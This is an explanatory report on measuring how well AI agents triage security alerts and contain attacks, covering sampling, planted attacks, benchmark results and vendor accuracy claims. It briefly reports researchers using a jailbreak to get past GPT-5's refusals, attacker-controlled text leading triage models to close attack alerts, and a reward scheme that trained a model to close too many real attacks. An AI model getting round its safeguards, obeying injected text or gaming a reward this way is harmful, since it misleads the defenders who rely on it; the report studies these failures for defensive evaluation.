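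A better method is to label every alert that either the agent or the analysts escalated, plus a random sample of those that both closed. Checking only the alerts on which they disagreed would leave out every attack that both missed. Two experienced people should label each alert separately, without seeing the agent's verdict, and with more time and more logs than triage allows. They still won't always agree. For *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of investigation agents, one security engineer labelled each case and a second reviewed it, and they agreed on 94.2% of the triage decisions. If two agents score 94% and 96% on labels like these, the difference may be due to which engineer did the labelling.

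Labels can also change over time. Investigations of real attacks at the supercomputing centre took 53 days on average, so it makes sense to recheck the labels a couple of months after the trial.

### Plant attacks, including unfamiliar ones

Since real attacks are too rare to measure recall, the team has to supply its own. A planted attack is a harmless simulated attack that the team slips in among real activity to see whether the agent notices. Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues (2020), in *SAIBERSOC*, describe how to do this in a working SOC:

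1. Build a library of recorded network traffic, with separate recordings for each phase of an attack, such as scanning, breaking in and taking control.
2. Combine recordings into a complete attack, and change the addresses so that it appears to hit the firm's own machines.
3. Feed the traffic to the SOC's sensors without telling the analysts when it will come, what kind of attack it is or which machines it concerns.
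4. Compare the resulting report with what the team knows about the attack, since it wrote the attack itself.

The method doesn't involve attacking a real machine. It comes from LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory, which also has to test a detector for rare events of unknown size. Rosso and colleagues tried it on 124 students who worked as analysts with a real SOC's equipment, some with a good configuration and some with a poor one, and it detected the difference in performance between the two groups. The trial didn't involve AI agents, but the method also applies to them because it depends only on the SOC's input and the verdict it produces.

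Replayed network traffic leaves no trace on the laptop it supposedly hit. This matters more for an agent than it did for the students, because an agent that checks the laptop will find it clean and may reasonably close the alert. The team therefore needs to plant matching records in every log the agent can search. Rosso and colleagues note that their recordings can be extended to system logs.

The planted attacks should include types that nobody had in mind when setting up the system. Canale wrote 16 attack types before tuning his detection rules and 10 afterwards. In a simulation, his complete pipeline, with Google's Gemini 4 model making the final decision on some alerts, detected 88% of attacks of the older types and 17% of the newer ones. He attributes the drop mainly to the tuned rules rather than the model. A test that used only the 16 older types would have greatly overstated the whole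 system's ability to detect new ones. Somebody who didn't configure the agent should choose the planted attacks, and the vendor shouldn't see the list.

D3 Security suggests another test, cutting off a data source in the middle of an investigation. The agent should then hand the alert to an analyst and name the missing source, rather than give a confident verdict anyway. D3 sells a product built around this principle, but buyers can try the test on any product in a demonstration.

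### Repeat alerts, and retest when the model changes

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so the team should submit some identical alerts several times, including alerts about attacks. If an agent catches a particular attack nine times out of ten, a single trial will usually show a pass. The team should repeat the test even if the model's randomness setting is zero. When Canale repeated one run of 169 alerts at that setting, every verdict stayed the same. In a later experiment at the same setting, however, Gemini 4 closed an alert about an attack when scoring it a second time, although the evidence had not changed.

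Each result also applies only to the model tested. Tsegai and colleagues ran the same agent design on the same 300 alerts with five open-weight models (which anybody can download), and recall ranged from 9% to 100%. The model with 100% recall raised many false alarms, and the best overall was one of the two smallest, so neither high recall nor model size would have been a safe guide to the best model. The spread in recall is reason enough to retest after every change of model.

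The vendor of a hosted product may change the model even when the customer has changed no settings, though a contract can require notice. The team should keep its labelled alerts and planted attacks so that it can rerun them in a day or two, and add new ones each time. In Canale's first three simulated periods, the pipeline lost none of the 25 attacks that depended on Gemini 4's verdict. In three new periods with the same configuration, the model caused it to lose four.

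### What a sample can prove

Suppose the team rechecks 300 closed alerts, chosen at random, and none turns out to be an attack. If the true share of attacks among closed alerts is p, the chance of finding none in 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 1%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of closed alerts are attacks. (A handy approximation for a check that finds nothing is 3 divided by the size of the sample.)

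The agent in the worked example closes about 9,791 alerts a day, so a 1% error rate would mean about 98 wrongly closed alerts. Only ten alerts a day are attacks, so the recheck hasn't ruled out that the agent closes all of them. An agent that closed every alert would pass this check about 74% of the time.

More rechecking lowers the limit, but slowly. A team that rechecked 300 closed alerts every week for a year and found no attacks could put the limit at about 0.02%, or two missed attacks a day, which is still a fifth of all the attack alerts. This figure holds only if the agent stayed the same all year, because changing the model would restart the count. It also assumes that the people rechecking recognise every attack, and the limit doubles if they would spot only half.

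Planted attacks are a far more efficient way to measure recall. If an agent catches 59 out of 59, the team can be 95% confident that its recall is at least 95%, because an agent with a recall of exactly 95% would catch them all with a probability of just under 5% (0.95⁵⁹). If the agent misses one, it has to catch 92 out of 93 to support the same claim. To support a recall of at least 99% with the same confidence, it has to catch 299 out of 299.

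A good agent can fail the test, since one with a true recall of 99% would catch all 59 attacks only about 55% of the time. Reporting a range is more informative. Tsegai and colleagues use Wilson intervals, a standard way of putting a margin of error on a percentage. An agent that catches 57 of 60 planted attacks has a measured recall of 95%, and by this method its true recall plausibly lies between 86% and 98%.

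These figures apply only to attacks like the ones planted, and the planted attacks have to differ from each other. Fifty-nine copies of one phishing email are closer to one test than to 59, and six attacks run ten times each are closer to six tests than to 60.

A team needs both checks because each covers what the other leaves out. Planted attacks measure recall only for attacks that somebody thought of. Rechecking closed alerts covers real activity, including attacks nobody anticipated, and lets the reviewers see why the agent closed each alert. They may find, for example, that it treated a failed search as a clean result, which is worth fixing even if it missed no attack this time. An agent that closed everything would probably pass the recheck but miss the first planted attack. Only the trial beside the analysts would show the 100% false-alarm rate of an agent that escalated everything,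 because that agent would catch all 59 planted attacks.

### How to read a vendor's accuracy claim

The first step is to find out which rate the vendor is quoting. Rapid7 (2025), a security vendor, says its AI triage has reached a "99.93% benign alert closure rate". This could mean that the AI closes 99.93% of harmless alerts. That would be an excellent false-alarm rate of 0.07%, but it would not show how many attacks the AI misses. The figure could also mean that 99.93% of the alerts the AI closes are harmless. In the worked example, the AI would then close about seven of the ten attack alerts each day.

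Five further questions settle most of what a buyer needs to know:

- Which alerts did the test cover? Results for suspicious programs on laptops may not hold for strange logins.
- Who set the labels, and did those people also help to train the system?
- What was the base rate?
- What happened to uncertain cases? Leaving out the alerts that the AI refers to a person makes the rest look better.
- Which version of the model did the vendor test, and when?

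*Charlotte AI*, a data sheet from the security vendor CrowdStrike, gives the accuracy of the company's agents in triage decisions as "over 98%".

CrowdStrike says the triage agent evaluates "first-party" detections, meaning those from its own products. When CrowdStrike (2025) announced the agent in February 2025, the agent handled detections from endpoints, such as laptops and servers. The later data sheet also covers identity and cloud detections but gives the same 98% figure without breaking it down by type, so a buyer can't tell whether it applies to identity detections such as the accountant's login from Brazil.

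The labels came from analysts in CrowdStrike's managed service. CrowdStrike states in a footnote that accuracy means matching those analysts' decisions, and it calls the figure an "agreement rate" in its announcement. It also developed the agent with the same team and trained it on millions of triage decisions. The figure therefore shows how well the agent imitates a group of experienced analysts, not how many attacks it catches.

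Neither the data sheet nor the announcement gives the share of detections that were real attacks. If it were 1%, an agent that dismissed every detection as a false alarm would agree with flawless experts 99% of the time. CrowdStrike's agent almost certainly doesn't work that way, but the published 98% figure doesn't rule it out. The figure also doesn't show whether the other 2% were mostly false alarms or mostly missed attacks. The agent gives each verdict a confidence score, but CrowdStrike doesn't say whether low-confidence verdicts counted towards the 98%. The company also doesn't give the model version, test date or sample size.

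CrowdStrike says in the data sheet that the agent saves customers more than 40 hours a week on average, counting five minutes for each alert, which works out at roughly 480 alerts or more. At 98% agreement, its analysts would have decided differently on up to about ten of those 480. A buyer should ask CrowdStrike how many of these disagreements were attacks whose alerts the agent had closed, and then plant some attacks to check the answer.

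## How often AI misjudges alerts and investigations

Several research teams have tested language models on alerts with known labels, counting missed attacks and false alarms separately. Even among well-known commercial models, the share of attack alerts missed ranged from 2% to 70%. That range depends only partly on the choice of model. It also depends on whether the agent has to find the evidence itself and what it concludes when a search finds nothing.

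### Two tests with very different results

Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, built a test called SIABench from two public collections of recorded network traffic. The team, from Concordia University and Canada's defence research agency, split the traffic into pieces of about 10,000 packets and ran them through two common detection tools to produce alerts. The model received one alert, the piece of traffic behind it and a set of analysis tools, and had to decide whether the alert was a true or false positive.

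GPT-5 was right on 98% of the 100 alerts from the first collection and 97.1% of the 35 from the second. Added together, the results for the four models tested look like this:

| Model | Attack alerts caught (of 55) | Harmless alerts recognised (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52 | 80 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 54 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 51 | 68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47 | 46 |

The two best models did well, but the test was too small to show whether GPT-5 or Claude misses fewer attacks. GPT-5 caught 52 of 55 attacks, which by the method in the previous section puts its true recall between 85% and 98%. A model with a perfect score on 80 harmless alerts could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 3.7%, or about 370 false alarms a day in a SOC with 9,990 harmless alerts a day.

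GPT-5 also ran into policy-violation errors on SIABench. Jajodia and colleagues got around them with a jailbreak, a prompt that makes a model ignore its safeguards. The model may refuse some investigations when a SOC uses it as supplied.

Tsegai and colleagues got far worse results with ALERT-BENCH, the test behind the 225 attack alerts in the previous section. They replayed four days of recorded logs through a working SIEM and gave the agent a single alert with no other information, so it had to decide what to search for. There were 1,247 alerts in all, and the model was an April 2025 version of GPT-4.1.

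Researchers tested the agent in five designs. The simplest made up to three searches and gave a verdict. Another made up to five, choosing each search based on the last result. A third ran that five-search investigation three times and took a majority vote. The other two reached a verdict and then reviewed it, one by criticising its own work and the other by writing and answering checking questions. The simplest design missed the fewest attack alerts, at 40.4%. The majority vote missed 54.2%, and the design with checking questions missed 70.2% while using more than six times as much text as the simplest.

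The most obvious explanation for the gap is that SIABench supplies the relevant evidence, whereas the agent has to find it in ALERT-BENCH. GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, missed only 15% of the attack alerts when it was given the traffic. But it called 34 of the 80 harmless alerts attacks, so it probably caught some of the real attacks because it was biased towards treating alerts as genuine.

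Finding the evidence can't be the whole explanation, because the simplest ALERT-BENCH agent still closed 27.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned records. GPT-5 is also a stronger model than GPT-4.1, and the data differ. Many of SIABench's attacks are traffic floods or password guessing, which are easy to recognise in a recording. In ALERT-BENCH, 187 of the 225 attack alerts come from a single rule triggered by a web server error message. One such error means little by itself, so the agent can recognise the attack only by noticing how many other errors surround it.

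Running the same model on both tests would show how much each difference matters. Until then, SIABench is the better guide to how well an assistant performs when it receives a complete file of evidence, and ALERT-BENCH to how well an agent performs when it investigates alone. Both tests used models from 2025, and newer models have since surpassed them.

### Why the agents closed alerts about attacks

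Tsegai and colleagues recorded all 6,235 investigations, and three patterns stand out in what the agents did before they missed an attack.

The agents treated empty searches as evidence that an alert was harmless. The agent that searched step by step closed 98.6% of the attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Across the five designs, 211 of the 602 misses came from investigations that found no records.

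An empty result shows only that one search found nothing, perhaps because the agent looked in the wrong place. Yet closing an alert on that basis usually looks sensible. Of the alerts that the agents closed without finding a record, 937 were harmless and 211 were attacks, so the agents were right 82% of the time. In a SOC where only one alert in a thousand comes from an attack, they would almost always be right.

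The link doesn't prove that empty searches caused the misses, since an obscure attack might both leave few records and be hard to judge. But some evidence suggests they did. On the 120 attack alerts where both the simplest agent and the step-by-step agent found records, they escalated similar numbers, 85 and 79 respectively. The step-by-step agent did worse overall because it more often found no records. Further searching didn't solve this problem. The agent escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when no search came back empty, but only 11.9% after two had.

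Asking an agent to check its own work made its verdicts less accurate. The self-criticising design changed 95 of its verdicts on review, correcting 16 errors and introducing 79. The checking questions corrected 25 errors and introduced 132. Self-criticism raised false alarms from 8 to 65, while the checking questions cut the number of attack alerts caught from 121 to 67. In 74 of its 95 changes, the self-criticising agent had found no new record and had only reinterpreted the evidence it already had.

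The agents also didn't search harder before closing an alert than before escalating it. Closing ought to require more evidence, because an analyst will still review a wrongly escalated alert but probably not a wrongly closed one. The number of searches differed by at most 25% between the two decisions, and in four of the five designs the agent had found fewer records before closing than before escalating.

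The evidence of an attack was usually available, since at least one of the five designs escalated 199 of the 225 attack alerts. All five missed the other 26. A SOC that ran all five designs and escalated every alert that any of them flagged would have had a recall of 88%. It would also have raised 143 false alarms from 1,022 harmless alerts, a rate of 14%, which would overwhelm the analysts in a real SOC.

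### One agent proposes, another objects, a third decides

Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA to counter these habits. It works as follows:

1. A planning agent requests searches, up to five in a round, and then commits to a verdict and names the evidence for it.
2. Ordinary software runs the searches and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed.
3. A challenging agent sees the verdict and the evidence but not the planner's reasoning. It looks for evidence that contradicts the verdict, or for something missing that could change it.
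4. A judging agent decides, or sends the case back with a note of what to look for. After three rounds it has to decide.

The judge needs concrete evidence of an attack to escalate. It can close only if it has positive evidence of a harmless cause, or if the search was thorough enough to justify closing without that evidence. A search that finds nothing is not enough by itself.

In one case, an employee's account logged in to its mailbox seven times in three minutes. The planner classified this as an attack, with 95% confidence, because no person logs in that fast. The challenger objected that all seven logins had succeeded and had come from the same address inside the company, as they would if a mail program kept reconnecting. The judge agreed and closed the alert, which was harmless.

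With GPT-4.1 and the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and raised 12 false alarms. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, more than any of the five earlier designs but only slightly more than the 18.0% that came from the attack. At the same error rates, a SOC that receives 10,000 alerts a day, ten of them from attacks, would have about 127 escalations to review each day. AIDA cost about 11 cents per alert, or roughly $1,100 a day for that SOC.

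This is a large improvement, but the challenger and judge may have contributed little to catching more attacks. In the full test, the judge overturned the planner's decision 31 times, each time correctly closing a false alarm. On a subset of 300 alerts, the planner alone caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, the same number as the complete system, and used less than a fifth as much text. Adding the challenger and judge reduced false alarms from five to one. The gain in recall must therefore come mostly from the planner and the software that runs its searches. A likely reason is that the planner has instructions to record an empty search as an open question, but the researchers didn't test that separately.

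The 3.1% miss rate is also based mostly on alerts from one kind of activity, an intruder scanning a website. AIDA caught 217 of those 220 alerts. It missed four of the other five attack alerts, including one of the two for an intruder gaining administrator rights. Five alerts are too few for an error rate, but an intruder with administrator rights is far more dangerous than one scanning a website.

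A simple playbook would have outperformed AIDA on this test. The scanning alerts came from two web-server rules, and no harmless alert in the sample came from either. Escalating every alert from those two rules and closing the rest would have caught 220 of the 225 attack alerts with no false alarms. This playbook would be unreliable in a real SOC, where ordinary visitors also trigger web-server errors, and its author would have to know in advance which rules the attacks would trigger. But because such a simple playbook nearly solves the test, the results are weak evidence of how AIDA would handle a varied day's alerts.

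Rieger, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification*, also found that a simple method did best. They tested eight language models and several older machine-learning methods on 178 manually labelled alerts. Several language models had strong recall, but a linear classifier, a small model that adds up weighted features of an alert, had the best balance of precision and recall. The language models were much worse at ranking alerts as low, medium, high or critical, and put too many harmless ones near the top. A buyer should therefore ask how an agent compares with simple rules or a small classifier on the same alerts, since either would be much cheaper to run.

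Tsegai and colleagues also tested AIDA on a second recorded attack, in which a smaller share of the alerts were real. It caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. It missed the remaining attack alert because the planner searched for a web address that the intruder had requested only once, found only the original alert, and the other two agents accepted that result. Separate agents can make the same mistake when they all read the same incomplete evidence.

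The same team designed both the test and AIDA, the system that did best on it, and adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the first attack. This is a legitimate way to develop a system, but AIDA still needs an independent test on a real company's logs. The researchers present AIDA as support for analysts and recommend that humans review high-impact decisions.

### What the model loses at the end of a detection system

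ALERT-BENCH counts missed alerts, but an attack that sets off several alerts can still be caught if one is missed. Canale counted whole attacks instead. His November 2026 preprint, which he wrote alone, tests a design he had proposed himself. The main experiments took place entirely in a simulated company of 200 people, which he modelled on Google's public descriptions of its own systems.

In one two-day run, software combined weak signals into alerts and detected 39 of 73 attacks. A language model then decided which alerts to close. Canale counted an attack as lost only if the model had closed every alert about it.

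| Triage | False alarms a day | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 0 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 17 (44%) |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 (31%) |
| Gemini 4 with search tools | 9.3 | 9 (23%) |

The first two models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also removed between 31% and 44% of the attacks. Letting Gemini 4 investigate with tools kept some of those attacks but also more false alarms. Gemini 4 is the most recent model in any of these tests, so the problem persists in newer models, although Canale ran it at low reasoning effort and a higher setting might do better.

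Every event the models cited was in the material they had received, so an analyst who checked only that the cited events were real would have approved the wrong verdicts too. Attackers can also influence some of the text the AI reads, and Canale found that this can lead it to close more alerts about attacks.

He then built a complete pipeline with a fixed rule outside the model. The rule sent any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more straight to an analyst, along with certain rare and severe signals. The model could close the remaining alerts only if it gave a confidence score of at least 0.9. Over three simulated periods, the pipeline detected 127 of 209 attacks, and the fixed rule sent 102 of those to analysts. Gemini 4 assessed the other 25 and closed none of them, and it cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

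Gemini 4 lost four attacks in three fresh periods with the same settings. That is not surprising, because even a model that lost one attack in ten would have a 7% chance of losing none out of 25. Some of the early success also came from duplication. The pipeline spread suspicion between linked accounts, devices and services, so one attack tended to raise several alerts, and Gemini 4 lost the attack only if it closed them all.

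Better input contributed more to the improvement than the hard limit did. When Canale removed the limit and replayed the same alerts, the model lost four more attacks. In one simulated period, Gemini 4 kept 37% of all attacks when it received alerts from the simpler software and 67% when it received them from the improved version, with the same number of false alarms. A hard limit is still worth having because it has little downside and protects the alerts most likely to matter, but it can't make up for poor alerts.

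Most of the attacks that the pipeline missed never reached the model. In the first three periods, 82 of the 209 attacks raised no alert, and 67 of those 82 were of types that Canale had held out when he tuned the detection rules. The pipeline found only 17% of attacks of these types. An organisation that measures only how well its agent judges alerts would overlook the attacks that raise none.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to a real company. The simulated company suffers about 49 attacks a day, and all its systems keep complete logs. Canale also ran his pipelines on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where testers had played the attackers. The pipelines detected the testers' activity only once while staying within 100 false alarms a day. Those records came from one source, so the pipelines had little to combine.

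### How training can teach a model to close too much

Some SOCs would rather train their own small model than send their logs to an outside provider. Canale tried this with an open-weight model from the Qwen family. After one round of training on labelled examples, he tested it on types of alert it had not seen before, and it wrongly closed 36% of those that were real attacks. He then used reinforcement learning, which has the model try many answers and rewards the better ones. The model did worse in all six runs, wrongly closing between 43% and 86% of those attack alerts.

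The rewards suggest why. The model earned 1 point for closing a harmless alert and lost 1 for closing an attack. If it sent the alert to an analyst instead, it earned half a point for an attack and nothing for a harmless alert. Let p be the chance that an alert comes from an attack. On average, the two choices then earn:

- closing: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p
- sending to an analyst: 0.5p

Closing an alert earns more whenever the probability that it is an attack is below 0.4. A model that had learned these rewards perfectly would close an alert to which it assigned a 39% chance of being an attack, which no sensible security team would want. Canale offers this as a hypothesis, because he couldn't observe what probabilities the model was assigning. A penalty five times as large for closing an attack gave mixed results, partly because of how the training method scales its rewards.

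A second round of ordinary training on examples worked much better, cutting wrongful closures of unfamiliar attack types to 13%. These figures come from one small model and one simulator, but they justify asking a vendor that trains its agent on analysts' verdicts how the training weighs a missed attack against a false alarm. They also justify repeating the tests with unfamiliar planted attacks after each round of training.

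### Stated confidence is a poor guide to correctness

Many products use the agent's own confidence to decide what happens next. Google Cloud's example playbook closes an alert automatically if the agent classifies it as a false positive with high confidence. This is safe only if the agent's high-confidence verdicts are nearly always right.

Canale measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the actual outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The stated confidence of one of his two Gemini models scored 0.25, no better than always saying 50%, and that of the other scored 0.18. For comparison, a model that always said 90% would score 0.25 if it were right 70% of the time, and 0.18 if it were right 79% of the time.

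The small models he trained reported a confidence of 0.9 on every answer because all their training examples contained that number. A hard limit that lets a model close alerts only at 0.9 or above does not restrain such a model. After one round of training, one such model missed 15 of the 25 attacks that depended on its verdict. The part of the limit that used the risk score still worked because other software produced that score.

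AIDA's challenger also scores the strength of its objection. The score predicted the judge's decisions but not AIDA's remaining errors. It was at least 0.8 in all 31 cases where the judge overturned the planner and never above 0.2 in the other 1,216. All 19 remaining errors (7 missed attack alerts and 12 false alarms) were among those 1,216.

Both examples come from single experiments, and another model or prompt might do better. A team can check its own agent by grouping the labelled alerts from its trial by stated confidence and counting the errors at each level. If alerts closed at "high confidence" contain as many attacks as those closed at "medium", the label should not affect what the agent may do alone. Canale suggests calculating confidence outside the model's text, for example from the probability the model assigns to each verdict, but he hasn't tested this.

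### Longer investigations

Triage requires choosing between two answers, while an investigation has to establish how the attacker got in, what they did and which machines they reached. To test this, Jajodia and colleagues asked 11 models 229 questions about 25 incidents from websites that train junior analysts. The table shows the four best models.

| Model | Incidents fully solved (of 25) | Average share of questions right | Wrong answers | Gave up or ran out of turns |
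|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 8 | 82% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 81% | 15% | 4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 71% | 24% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 58% | 19% | 26% |

Even the best model failed to answer at least one question correctly in 17 of the 25 incidents. Each incident has about nine questions, and the answers often depend on each other. If the model fails to extract a malicious file from the network traffic, for example, it can't answer any later question about that file. This was the most common cause of failure for both of the newest models. An investigation report that is 82% right may therefore omit a machine that the attacker controls.

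The newer models fail less often, but their failures are harder to notice. GPT-4o gave up or ran out of turns in more than half of its failures, so an analyst would know that the question was still open. About three-quarters of GPT-5's failures were wrong answers, which an analyst couldn't tell from correct ones without checking them.

The models were best at recognising scans and other preparations for an attack. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered all of those questions correctly, compared with 74% of questions about how attackers had hidden their activity and 71% about how they had got in. It answered a third of the questions correctly on the one hard memory forensics case, which involved searching a copy of a computer's working memory.

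The models may have seen published solutions to some exercises during training. To check, the researchers gave GPT-5 four exercises published after its training data ended, and it answered 17 of 20 questions correctly. This suggests that memory explains little of its score. The exercises are still easier than real work in some ways, because someone else has already chosen the questions and all 25 incidents were real attacks rather than false alarms.

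ExCyTIn-Bench and CyberSOCEval, two other benchmarks often mentioned in discussions of AI for SOCs, test skills that an investigator needs, but neither requires a decision on whether to close an alert. Their scores therefore do not measure how many attacks an agent would miss. ExCyTIn-Bench has agents answer questions about an attack by searching tables of security logs, so like ALERT-BENCH it requires them to find the evidence. CyberSOCEval covers the analysis of malicious software and of reports about attackers, partly through multiple-choice questions.

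The scores in the table are dated, since the newest models tested were GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Current models would probably do better, given that GPT-4o scored 58% and GPT-5 scored 81%. It is less clear that they would stop treating an empty search as evidence that nothing is wrong, because that depends partly on how the agent is set up.

### Results from working SOCs

There is less evidence from real alerts. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) used several thousand investigation records from working SOCs. Four of the seven authors work for Fluency Security, a vendor. Their system, which divides the work between specialised agents, reached an F1 score of 0.78 on alerts that needed action, against 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, so at 0.78 the two can't both be above 78%. The system's score is well below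 AIDA's 0.958 on replayed logs, which may mean that real alerts are harder, though the models and labels also differ.

Wei and colleagues also report that the false-positive rate fell from 24.9% to 14.2%. They say this rate is based on verdicts that an alert needed no action, which is not the usual definition, so it is hard to compare with other studies. The main results don't separately include recall, which would show how many real problems the system closed. The improvement also increased the time needed for a typical alert from 45 seconds to about two and a half minutes.

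In *WARDEN*, Zane's master's thesis from Venice, an agent investigated 60 real alerts, and analysts were satisfied with 90% of the results. That figure does not measure accuracy, because an analyst can be satisfied with a well-written explanation of a wrong verdict. The most useful finding may be that fixed rules settled 15% of the cases in a tenth of a second each, without a language model.

Other field results measure speed. For *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou worked as entry-level analysts in a university SOC and handled eight real tickets twice, once by hand and once with an AI assistant. They report that the assistant cut handling time by about 40%. However, people are quicker at a ticket the second time, and on the four tickets handled first with the assistant, it saved only 4% overall. The fairest comparison is between first attempts,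 which took about 10 minutes with the assistant and 16 without. That supports the 40% figure, but it compares two different sets of four tickets, so one unusually long ticket could change the result a lot.

The strongest field evidence on missed attacks is still the 1.36% figure from the AACT study in the previous section. That figure may leave out attacks that the analysts also dismissed, and it comes from a system that doesn't investigate as an agent does.

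### How often people get it wrong

A missed-attack rate of 3% or 40% is hard to judge without knowing how many attacks human analysts would have missed. None of the studies above had analysts triage the same test alerts as the AI under normal working conditions and scored both against known answers. Jajodia and colleagues wanted to test models at the level of a junior analyst, but the 14 professionals who helped validate the questions rated them without having to answer them.

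Indirect evidence suggests that people make a fair number of mistakes. The two security engineers who labelled SIR-Bench disagreed on 5.8% of the triage decisions. If each decision had one right answer, at least one of them was wrong every time they disagreed, so their average error rate was at least 2.9%. They were experienced, and one was reviewing the other's work, so analysts working alone through a night shift probably do worse. The junior analysts whom Kersten and colleagues observed looked at evidence about the suspected attack itself in only 58% of their investigations. Skipping that step resembles the failure in ALERT-BENCH, where agents closed alerts without finding any evidence, although a verdict reached that way can still be right.

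People also leave many alerts unopened. Suppose a team opens half of its alerts and catches 95% of the attacks among them. If attacks are equally common among the unopened alerts, the team misses 52.5% of all attack alerts, which is worse than the simplest agent in ALERT-BENCH. In practice the team should do somewhat better, since analysts try to open the most serious alerts first. An equally skilled team that opens every alert would miss only 5%, and replacing that team with the same agent would be dangerous.

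The same agent can therefore help one SOC and harm another. The safest place to start is with alerts nobody would otherwise read. Any attack the agent finds there is a gain, as long as its false alarms don't distract analysts from more serious alerts and nobody assumes the alerts it closes are harmless.

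## When AI isolates machines and disables accounts by itself

Finding an attack among unread alerts helps only if a person or software then stops it. An agent that mistakes harmless activity for an attack during triage wastes an analyst's time. If the agent can also isolate machines and disable accounts, the same mistake stops somebody's work within seconds.

### What each action interrupts and how to undo it

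Suppose the thief who logged in as the accountant has also put a malicious program on her laptop. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* describes most of the actions available in Defender, the company's security software. Competing products offer similar ones.

| Action | What it interrupts | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a device | Its network traffic, except the link to the security service | An analyst releases it |
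| Contain a device | Traffic between it and the firm's protected machines | An analyst releases it |
| Contain a user | The user's network logons, file sharing and remote sessions on protected machines | An administrator undoes it, or it lapses within five days |
| Disable an account | New logins with that account | An administrator re-enables it |
| Restrict programs | Any program without a Microsoft-issued signature | An analyst removes the restriction |

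Isolation takes effect on the laptop itself, so the laptop must be running the security software. When a device is contained, every protected machine blocks communication with it, so containment suits devices without the software, such as a visitor's laptop or an old printer. The instruction can take up to five minutes to reach the other machines.

The same action can do far more damage on one machine than on another. Isolating a server that hosts virtual machines also cuts off all of those machines, and containing a router can disconnect everyone who connects through it. On domain controllers, the servers that check logins across a Windows network, Microsoft blocks only certain ports and directions of traffic, so that staff can keep logging in while the attack is contained.

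Releasing an isolated laptop usually takes the press of a button, but the laptop has to receive the instruction. Microsoft warns that machines behind some web proxies may not recover from isolation, and that a machine sending all its traffic through a VPN can't reach the security service once isolated. If a Windows machine doesn't respond, somebody can run a script on the machine itself. Only someone with one of the most powerful administrator roles in the company can undo the containment of a user, and a small firm may have nobody with that role available at night.

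Some of these actions have permanent effects. Containing a user ends that person's remote desktop sessions and every program running in them, and releasing the user doesn't bring back unsaved work or finish a half-completed payroll run. Wiping a machine destroys any data that isn't backed up. Even a restart erases the machine's working memory, which may hold the only trace of the attacker. Microsoft says a security team can undo all of its automatic actions, but lifting a block doesn't restore everything it interrupted.

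### A product that contains attacks automatically

Microsoft's automatic attack disruption, a feature of Defender, takes most of these actions without asking. Microsoft describes three stages:

1. The software combines signals from laptops, accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident.
2. It identifies the machines and accounts that the attacker controls.
3. It contains or disables them while the attack is still going on.

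The software uses several kinds of machine learning, including decision trees, neural networks and small language models. It chooses from a short list of fixed actions, so it is easier to test than an agent that plans its own investigation.

Microsoft requires detectors that trigger containment to have at least 99% precision on real production data, so at most about one containment in a hundred should hit something harmless. New detectors first run in audit mode, recording what they would have done without acting, and Microsoft gradually releases those that pass to customers. Measured precision is a much better basis for action than a model's own reported confidence of 99%.

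Microsoft itself decides which containments count as correct in the 99% figure, using both machine learning and its own experts. The figure comes from production data across many customers, so it may be too optimistic for a firm with unusual software. Because it measures precision, it also leaves out attacks the software fails to stop.

Customers can exclude accounts, groups of devices and network addresses. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against this, because an attacker may be using one of the excluded machines. Customers have to open a support case to turn the feature off completely.

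Microsoft's configuration guide says that attack disruption can act without approval on devices in groups set to a "semi" automation level. This applies even to the semi level whose description states that all remediation actions need approval, so a firm can't rely on that level to keep a person in charge of its servers. Only "no automated response" exempts a device group, and it also switches off automated investigation there. The guide also warns that software that regularly re-enables the accounts of all current employees could give an attacker back a disabled account in the middle of an attack.

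Automatic isolation of workstations is the newest action, and Microsoft gives an example from QNET, a direct-selling company. After two detection systems flagged a malicious program on one machine, the software triggered isolation in 102 seconds and completed it 26 seconds later. No further malicious activity followed, and the machine was already cut off when QNET's analysts took over.

That is fast, but the 128 seconds are counted from detection. The user had opened the malicious file between 08:30 and 09:22, so the attacker may have had about three to 55 minutes on the machine. The vendor also chose this success story, and nobody can know how far the attack would have spread if an analyst had handled it.

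### The argument from speed

The main argument for automatic containment is that people are too slow. Breakout time is the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest case at 27 seconds. The average was 48 minutes in 2024 (Expansión, 2026, *Los ciberdelincuentes ya usan IA y pueden requerir solo 27 segundos*). In one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes of first access (Salivio, 2026, *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike*).

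An analyst never gets the full 29 minutes, because they are counted from the break-in. The alert comes later, and somebody then has to open it, read the evidence and decide what to do. Once the intruder has reached a second machine, isolating the first no longer ends the attack, and the team has to look for every other foothold. ITmedia's *「90日間ログ保持」はもう古い* (2026) summarises a report by Google's security firm Mandiant, which says that ransomware groups also target backups. A late response may therefore leave the company unable to restore its data.

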